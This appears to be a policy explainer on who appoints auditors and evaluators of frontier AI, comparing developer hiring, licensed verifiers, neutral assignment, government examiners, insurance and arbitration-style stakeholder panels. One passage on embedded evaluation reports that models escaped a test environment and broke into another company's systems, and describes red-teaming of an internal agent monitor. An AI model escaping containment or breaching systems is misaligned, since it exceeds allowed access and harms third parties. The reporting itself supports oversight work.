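# Stakeholder-appointed evaluator panels for auditing frontier AI systems

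## What evaluator panels are and who picks AI auditors today

A stakeholder-appointed panel is a group of evaluators in which parties with a stake in the finding nominate at least two of the members. Commercial arbitration relies heavily on such panels. In AI governance, they are one possible way to choose the outsiders who check a frontier AI developer. The developer holds the models and records, and usually has the money to pay for the work. A regulator has legal authority. The affected parties, meaning people or groups who may be harmed by an AI system but neither build nor regulate it, have no formal role in most schemes, although a lenient finding may harm them the most. A panel could seat a nominee from each. Today, a single party, most often the developer, almost always makes the choice.

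"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Legislators need a definition that a court can apply, so they tend to use the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning.

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or answering questions about a dangerous pathogen, and recording what it does. Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, with access to information that the public does not have. Auditors may run evaluations too, but they can also find problems at a company whose model passed every test, such as managers skipping a review that the company's own safety policy required.

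The choice of auditor is sensitive because auditors may need non-public access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what an assessor may need from the developer: system documentation, training data, testing protocols, pre-release error data and interviews with staff. A company has fair reasons to care who sees all that, but it also has an interest in what the assessor concludes.

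### The three-member tribunal

The best-known model of a panel with opposed nominees is three-member arbitration. In a contract dispute, for example, the buyer names one arbitrator, the seller names another, and a third presides. Under the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, the first two arbitrators choose the third. If one side names nobody within thirty days, or the first two cannot agree on a presiding member within thirty days, an outside body called the appointing authority fills the seat. The three hear the case and decide by majority. An outvoted member may write a dissent explaining why they disagree, but cannot block the decision.

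The party-appointed arbitrators are not supposed to act as advocates. Under the UNCITRAL rules, all three arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence, and a party may challenge any of them on that ground.

A neutral-chair panel applies the tribunal's structure to AI, with two nominees from opposed parties and a neutral chair who presides. The two nominees, the two parties or an outside body may choose the chair. A three-nominee panel has one nominee each from the developer, the regulator and the affected parties, and no neutral member. When the nominees on a neutral-chair panel split, the chair's vote decides. On a three-nominee panel, any two nominees can outvote the third, so the developer's nominee needs only one other nominee's support to win a vote.

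### Separate powers over one evaluator

"Choosing an evaluator" covers several powers, which different bodies can hold. To nominate is to put a name forward, to appoint is to fill the seat, and to confirm is to approve or reject a name that another party has put forward. The other powers are paying the evaluator, which includes setting the fee and supplying the money, and removing the evaluator before the work is done.

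The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), one of the main arbitration institutions, splits these powers between the parties and itself. Each party nominates an arbitrator, who must be confirmed by the ICC's court, which is an administrative body, or by its secretary general. The court appoints the presiding arbitrator unless the parties have agreed on another method. The parties pay the ICC, usually in equal shares, and the court sets the arbitrators' fees. A party that wants an arbitrator removed must bring a challenge, which the court decides. A party therefore has real influence over who is appointed but very little over that person afterwards.

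AI law has added the power to decide in advance who is eligible, which arbitration mostly lacks. Most of the American schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. The government approves a pool of IVOs and somebody else picks from it, so a licence works like confirming an IVO in advance for every case.

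### Who picks now: voluntary arrangements

The developer usually holds nearly all of these powers. Kalkar and colleagues write that external evaluation typically happens when a frontier company opts in or commissions and pays for the work. The company then largely decides what the evaluators assess, who runs the tests and what the public can read. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges, and Anthropic later set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. These arrangements may give evaluators much better access, but the developers still choose the evaluators.

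The White House accord of September 2026 follows the same pattern. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its four commitments, which had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, announce a roadmap for technical safety controls and "hire an external auditor", which leaves the hiring to the developer. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

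### Who picks now: American laws and bills

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside audits compulsory. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual third-party audit on catastrophic risk from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. In their survey of American legislation, Kalkar and colleagues found that the law gives no public body the power to assign or approve auditors. Developers therefore presumably choose their own, subject to those two conditions.

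The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its July text provides for two outside checks, with different rules for choosing who does each one.

The first is a yearly compliance audit of "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years. Each must publish a safety framework and then "retain a third party" to audit whether it has followed the framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety, but needs no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The developer receives the report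 first, and then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the government.

The bill adds a continuing assessment by an IVO for "very large" developers, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts that group at roughly five companies. The IVO has a harder job than the compliance auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own framework. It must judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough, which under the bill depends on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The choice of assessor matters because two honest assessors could disagree about whether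 the benefits outweigh that risk.

Here too the developer "shall retain" the IVO, but it must choose from a pool that the government controls. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, would license IVOs. Each applicant submits a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and must demonstrate independence from the AI industry. The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, whereas the developer gets the findings of the compliance audit first.

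The power to revoke a licence gives the government some influence over how an IVO behaves after a developer hires it. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if something compromises the IVO's independence or if its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also do so if models the IVO verified turn out to have lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A lenient IVO would therefore risk its whole business to please one client. The strength of this deterrent would depend on how readily an Under Secretary used the power and whether failures came to light.

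Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since released a revised version of the July bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it in early December with two new proposals and found that it still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, is not formally on the new one. The selection and payment terms described above are from the July bill. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but it would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, so developers would not choose their evaluators.

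California's SB 813 regulates evaluators (IVOs) but doesn't require AI developers to use them. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms that it became law on 9 September 2026, though some commentary in August had wrongly described it as dead. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation over problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible".

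Early versions of the bill gave the power to designate IVOs to the Attorney General, and a later one gave it to a new commission on AI standards and safety. The final text gives it to the agency. The legal benefit of hiring an IVO also shrank. At first, certification would have been a defence against liability in a lawsuit over harm, then only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the law as passed, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. A developer that dislikes the available IVOs can therefore decline to hire any of them and give up only a modest legal benefit.

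Connecticut enacted a smaller scheme in May 2026. HB 5222 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot. Companies can volunteer their systems for assessment against standards the state sets. Kalkar and colleagues note that a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives it a reason to take part.

### Who picks now: the European Union

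The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission choose the evaluator. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting the board of member-state representatives, either to check compliance when the documents it has requested prove insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel. The Commission also selects that panel, and every expert on it must be independent of AI providers. The developer must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary, and has no right under the Act to nominate anyone.

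Article 92 leaves the detailed procedure for selecting experts to implementing rules, which the Commission also adopts, subject to a vote in a committee of member states. So one institution decides whether to evaluate, who does the work and, largely, how experts are selected.

| Arrangement | Status | Who picks the evaluator | Who decides who is eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Developer | No outside body among the December commitments |
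| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits compulsory from 2028 | Developer, by implication | No designating body; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill (July 2026 text) | Developer | No licence; conditions on competence and financial interests |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill (July 2026 text) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Under Secretary of Commerce |
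| California SB 813 | Law, use of IVOs voluntary | Any company that wants an assessment | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, voluntary pilot | Company that opts in | Department of Consumer Protection |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Government |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | European Commission | European Commission |

### Whether any AI regime uses stakeholder nomination

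None of these arrangements lets several stakeholders each nominate an evaluator. The survey by Kalkar and colleagues also covers an Ohio bill, under which the state's Attorney General would license IVOs, and a June 2026 federal discussion draft that gives the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Wherever their table lists a designating authority, it is a single public one. Stakeholder-appointed panels therefore have no track record in AI oversight, and evidence about how nominees behave has to come from other fields.

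Several schemes give stakeholders a say in something other than the choice of auditor. The early drafts of SB 813 called the assessors "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", but the Attorney General was to designate them, and stakeholders had only a right to give input on the regulations. Under the final law, the agency must convene working groups on standards and criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society groups, among others, "as appropriate". This input shapes the rules that an IVO works under, but the assessed company still decides which IVO, if any, assesses it.

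Expert panels also appear in other roles. The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but they would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences rather than assess developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel closer to a tribunal. When a company disputes an assessor's technical findings, a "skilled IVO panel" that took no part in the original work would review them. An independent fund would pay for the review, and its administrator would pick the panel, which may be a single IVO or a group. They borrowed the idea from the British financial regulator, which can require an expert review of a firm at the firm's own expense. A separate arbitration authority would make binding decisions on disputes over access to information. The proposal adopts the neutral decision-maker and final ruling of arbitration,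 but the parties would not nominate members. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, but that panel is part of a commercial contract, and regulators and affected parties have no seat on it.

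## The two main alternatives to stakeholder nomination

People who propose outside audits of frontier AI disagree about who should choose the auditor. One design lets the developer hire an auditor from a pool that someone else has vetted, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. The other has a neutral body assign the auditor and pay the fee.

### The case for letting developers hire

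Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model and promotes it to legislators, argues mainly that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any statute, so a law that prescribes one testing method may soon prescribe the wrong one. It proposes that the government set a public standard, such as adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and license competing organisations to check whether companies meet it. These verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for new legislation. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which does not accept corporate donations.

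Developers' freedom to choose their verifier matters to this argument because verifiers need customers to compete for. This freedom also makes a voluntary scheme more attractive. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity. On this view, a developer might prefer a tough verifier, since customers and courts would give its approval more weight.

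*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller case for private auditors. Many of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more of them would not tell outsiders whether a company's safety claims are true. Governments may lack the technical expertise, staff and agility to do all the checking themselves. The paper therefore proposes giving private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, deep access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

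They grade audits on a scale of four assurance levels. At level 1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's word and looks at the organisation as a whole. An auditor at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, outsiders have to trust the auditor to press a company hard on claims the auditor cannot fully verify, so the auditor's independence is especially important.

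Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for that independence. A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. People moving in either direction between an audit firm and a company it audits would observe a cooling-off period. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs. Firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and no single client would supply a material share of their revenue. Other professions usually set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Because so few companies build frontier models, a specialist auditor could struggle to stay under that limit, and AI may need a higher one. The shortage of experts may also force a compromise on cooling-off periods. Someone who had recently left a frontier company could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not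 lead the audit.

An oversight board would supervise the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke accreditation. It might test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To make the board harder to capture, Brundage and colleagues would reserve many of its seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Their design therefore gives different parties a say in appointing the board, but not in appointing the audit team.

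They do not defend payment by the developer. They warn that even if the fee does not depend on the audit's result, an auditor may expect future work to depend on it. They want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but recommend none in particular because the evidence is thin. Their argument for private auditors with deep access would hold equally well if a neutral body hired the auditors.

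### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues for giving evaluators more access. Most outside evaluators test a model through an external interface, so they learn little about whether the developer would notice its own AI agents misbehaving on internal systems. An embedded evaluator would usually work in the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. The evaluator could examine live systems, question staff and follow up on unexpected findings. The developer could also keep tighter physical control over sensitive material than if it sent the material out.

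Two short pilots took place in 2026. In March, one staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

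Charnock and colleagues propose making such work continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions. These terms would help, but an evaluator invited by a company still depends on its goodwill. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need access to the next model may feel pressure to soften what they publish about the current one. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already arisen.

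Embedding does not require the developer to choose the evaluator, though. Government examiners already work inside American banks, and government inspectors inside meat plants.

### The "issuer pays" objection

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, an arrangement called "issuer pays". The agencies were a qualified pool, since the government had designated them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors ended up relying on AAA labels for securities backed by risky subprime mortgages.

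Some research suggests that the incentive influenced ratings, though the agencies may have made honest mistakes about a new kind of product. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

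*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) applies the objection to IVOs. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find the most lenient one. Weil thinks competition would therefore make verification laxer, while Fathom expects it to improve verification. Certification that also protects a company from lawsuits would make matters worse, because the company would do whatever earns that protection instead of whatever reduces risk. The final version of California's SB 813 largely avoids this second problem by making the legal benefit small.

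Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of a lenient verifier. But Weil thinks that to police verifiers properly, a public body would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements and enough independence to withstand pressure from powerful firms. If the government had such a body, it would have much less reason to outsource verification.

Weil's point is strong but not decisive, because checking a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than carrying out all of them. The rarity of catastrophes is a harder problem. A verifier could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong, so a regulator that waits for failures will learn very little about which verifiers are lenient. It would need to base revocations on regular inspections of the verifiers' work.

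Another reply cites Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the testing. Weil answers that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and they wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay today, but buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. But a frontier model may harm people who never bought or used it. For example, a company whose servers are attacked by a rogue model has no say in which evaluator the model's developer hires.

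### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. They justify charging the companies on the grounds that developers create the risk, profit from the product and know most about it. American drug regulation works in a similar way. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the agency decides whether a product is safe. The AI version would run as follows:

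1. A law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee would reflect the expected workload, including the complexity of the assessment and the number of significant changes to a company's models, with a sliding scale for firms of different sizes.
2. A fund administrator would collect the money. It would sit within the body that designates IVOs but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs would have a role. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year.
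3. The administrator would divide the money between five accounts. The core account would pay for evaluations. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. The remaining accounts would cover shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration.
4. An allocation committee would oversee assignments. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts and step aside when they had one. Companies and IVOs could give technical advice on the request for bids, but could not vote on who won.
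5. IVOs would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The administrator would first screen the plans for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, and would compare prices only among those that passed. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work between them or choose competitively.
6. The company could object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications.
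7. The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO finished collecting data and when it submitted the final assessment. Payment would depend on certified evaluators having followed the approved plan. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The findings would go to the company and the designating body, but the administrator would not see them. The administrator therefore could not easily reward an IVO for reaching a particular conclusion, although it would consider the designating body's reviews of the IVO's past work.

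The company would be in a weaker position than a party in arbitration, since it would nominate nobody and keep only a narrow right to challenge.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for this approach comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Originally, the plants hired and paid their own auditors.

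That system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, certified auditors and reviewed their certification every two years. An audit team could cover at most fifteen plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. In practice there was little checking. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

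The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, entered the new system, and the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
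- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of real measurements and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen, but not where.
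- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

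Under the old system, the auditors' figures were badly wrong. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking remarkable. The new system reduced that clustering but did not end it:

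| System | Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-check readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings at plants under the old system met the standard, but auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%, and removed nearly 70% of the average gap between reported and actual pollution levels.

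Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they audited a plant in the new system. This suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the difference didn't arise only because better auditors signed up for the new system. Duflo and colleagues also compared the gap between audits and back-checks within the same firms, and found a smaller and less certain effect in the same direction.

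About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research centre, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall was 0.11 standard deviations.

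Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore mattered most to the plants most likely to face severe penalties. An AI audit would similarly need somebody willing to act on a bad finding.

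In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms statewide. J-PAL describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits a plant. The plants pay a fixed price.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate assignment

All the plants in the new system got every change at once, so random assignment may not have been what made their auditors more honest. The auditors' fee was also nearly twice the usual one. Duflo and colleagues say that the sample was too small to test each change separately.

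They did find clues about two of the other parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The other plants had no similar jump, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a back-check at one of their clients. The study has no comparable evidence on random assignment alone.

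The researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Assignment would also achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement. These are plausible arguments for adopting the whole package, but the experiment did not test them.

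The experiment is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay an auditor whom nobody checks, but it provides far less evidence about a nominee whose pay and supervision the company doesn't control. It had no group of plants that chose their own auditors while somebody else set the fee, paid it and repeated some of the measurements, which is the comparison needed to choose between panels and neutral assignment. If those auditors had reported as honestly as assigned ones, the case for taking away the plant's choice would be much weaker.

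AI audits would also be harder to back-check. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with a numerical limit. Evaluators can rerun some tests of a model, but no instrument measures whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Random assignment may also suit AI less well, because there are few developers and few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it surely would at a frontier AI company.

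### The trouble with relying on a neutral body

The main objection to neutral assignment is that someone has to select the body that assigns evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues call for an "independently selected" allocation committee, but their description of it does not specify who would select its members. A developer, government or ideological faction that gained influence over the committee could affect every audit at once. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

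Another difficulty is measuring performance, as the attempt to reform credit ratings after 2008 showed. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to look for an alternative to issuers choosing and paying the rating agencies. One idea was an independent commission to select agencies for structured products, but it failed because it was hard to measure how well an agency performs. The commission would have needed a performance measure to decide which agencies got the work, and once it chose one, the agencies might all have adopted whatever methods scored well. AI evaluation has few validated methods, so it would face the same problem.

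Part of the reply is that a neutral body needs very little discretion. Gujarat's software gives officials no choice over who audits a plant. An AI fund could use a committee to decide which IVOs were competent for a given job and then draw one at random. Kalkar and colleagues allow for rotation between qualified IVOs, which is similar. A random draw would limit favouritism in individual cases, but whoever decided which IVOs were competent would still have considerable power.

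### Government examiners

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes starting with government examiners. No healthy market in independent verification organizations (IVOs) exists, so government teams would test models and inspect safety practices at every covered developer. They would check whether a company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework met federal minimum standards. Private verifiers might later take on some of the compliance work, but the government would never delegate the decision about whether a framework is adequate.

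The change would happen in three phases, separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the first, the government conducts every examination. In the second, each developer also selects an accredited IVO to examine it. In the third, the developer selects one IVO and the government assigns another, though government examiners would still do some of the work. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer and require both IVOs and government teams to rotate.

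The third phase is the closest of these proposals to a panel with opposed nominees. The two IVOs would examine the same developer, and a large difference between their assessments would prompt a review. If the review found bad faith, the IVO responsible could lose its accreditation. However, the IVOs would produce separate assessments instead of voting on a joint finding, the government would settle disagreements, and nobody would represent the affected parties.

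Fathom and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can keep up with the technology. ARI replies that, with dedicated funding and special hiring powers, the government could build the necessary expertise. It expects the volume of work to be the harder problem and would use private verifiers to help handle it. This also offers an answer to Weil's dilemma, since a government might be able to judge the quality of an audit even if it lacks the staff to do every audit itself.

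Political independence is harder to achieve. ARI's own blueprint says the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". To address this, it proposes setting criteria in statute and having courts review emergency orders. Those limits would constrain how officials use a finding more than how examiners produce it.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

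Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety practices itself or hire specialists to do it. Underestimating the risk would cost the insurer money in claims, and overestimating it would lose the client to a competitor. The insurer's money would stay at risk throughout the policy, so it would have a reason to keep monitoring the developer, and it could make cover conditional on fixing problems. Weil compares this with American car insurers, which pay for accidents and so fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

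The developer could still shop around under this system, but leniency would cost the insurer money. The government's task would also be simpler, because it could set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers could pay without judging whether a model is safe.

Insurers may struggle to get the information they need. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the safety controls those clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and even then insurers never built a system for verifying such controls. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer is hard to evaluate, which would reward openness. He also points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.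 These precedents don't guarantee accurate premiums, and a wealthy developer might pay extra to stay opaque.

The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. If a disaster of that size would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has little financial reason to distinguish it from one ten times larger, and it may ignore both if they are very unlikely. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep targeted public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. The insurance model would therefore still need a public body to examine the developer for extreme catastrophic risks, or to choose someone who can.

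## The case for letting each stakeholder nominate an evaluator

Each stakeholder nominates one member of the panel, whereas the other designs let a single party or body choose the evaluator. No AI law or bill described so far creates such a panel, but arbitration institutions have settled most of the same details, and a legislature could borrow from their rules.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could use it to break into hospitals or power companies. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for attacks, watches accounts for signs of abuse and reserves the strongest features for security firms it has vetted. Before the release, a panel must judge whether these safeguards are adequate. The developer, the regulator and the affected parties may each nominate a member. Hospitals and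 power companies could plausibly represent the affected parties here, although it is often much harder to decide who should.

Stakeholders could be free to name anyone without a conflict of interest, as parties are in most arbitrations, or they could have to choose from a roster. The Court of Arbitration for Sport requires a roster, which in 2008 had 267 names on its general list and 61 on a list for football. Jan Paulsson, an arbitrator and the best-known critic of party appointment, describes the system in *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?*, a 2009 post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog. He thinks a roster can work if it is long and inclusive, but warns that an institution could skew it towards an in-group. A long list would be difficult to assemble for AI audits because few people can test a frontier model's safeguards.

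Each party could then challenge the others' nominees for bias, as in arbitration. At ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states, the two remaining members of the tribunal can rule on such a challenge. An AI panel would do better to use an outside appointing authority, since two nominees with a common interest could otherwise remove the third. The parties could also be allowed to object without giving a reason. *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?* (Paulsson, 2017) describes opposing lawyers who agree to let each side veto the other's choice once or twice.

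The Netherlands Arbitration Institute has used a method for choosing a chair that gives the parties influence without letting either side propose a candidate. The institute sends each party the same list of candidates. Each party crosses out anyone it has a major objection to, ranks the rest and returns the list within two weeks, without seeing the other's answers. Albert Jan van den Berg, who ran the procedure for about eight years, wrote in a comment on Paulsson's post that the two sides' preferences coincided in 70–80% of cases. Three stakeholders would presumably agree less often than two.

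The members would vote on a single question fixed in advance, whether the safeguards are adequate for the developer's planned release. If they could also vote for "adequate with conditions", they might split among three answers. The panel would then publish its finding, each member's vote, the majority's reasons and any dissent, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Most arbitral tribunals make less public, but hospitals could not learn anything from a nominee who had to keep everything confidential.

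### Three ways to fill the seats

A three-nominee panel gives every stakeholder a seat and requires two votes for a finding. A neutral-chair panel has only two seats for nominees, so one stakeholder can't nominate anyone. The developer and the regulator could fill those seats, which would exclude the affected parties. Alternatively, the regulator could write the standard and leave the nominations to the developer and the affected parties, whose interests are more clearly opposed. A four-member panel has room for a chair and all three nominees, but its votes can tie.

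The choice can change the result even when nobody changes their mind. In the cyber example, suppose the developer's and the regulator's nominees consider the safeguards adequate, while the affected parties' nominee and the neutral chair do not.

| Panel | Votes (adequate–inadequate) | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Three nominees | 2–1 | Adequate |
| Developer's and regulator's nominees, neutral chair | 2–1 | Adequate |
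| Developer's and affected parties' nominees, neutral chair | 1–2 | Inadequate |
| Three nominees and a chair with a casting vote | 2–2 | Inadequate |
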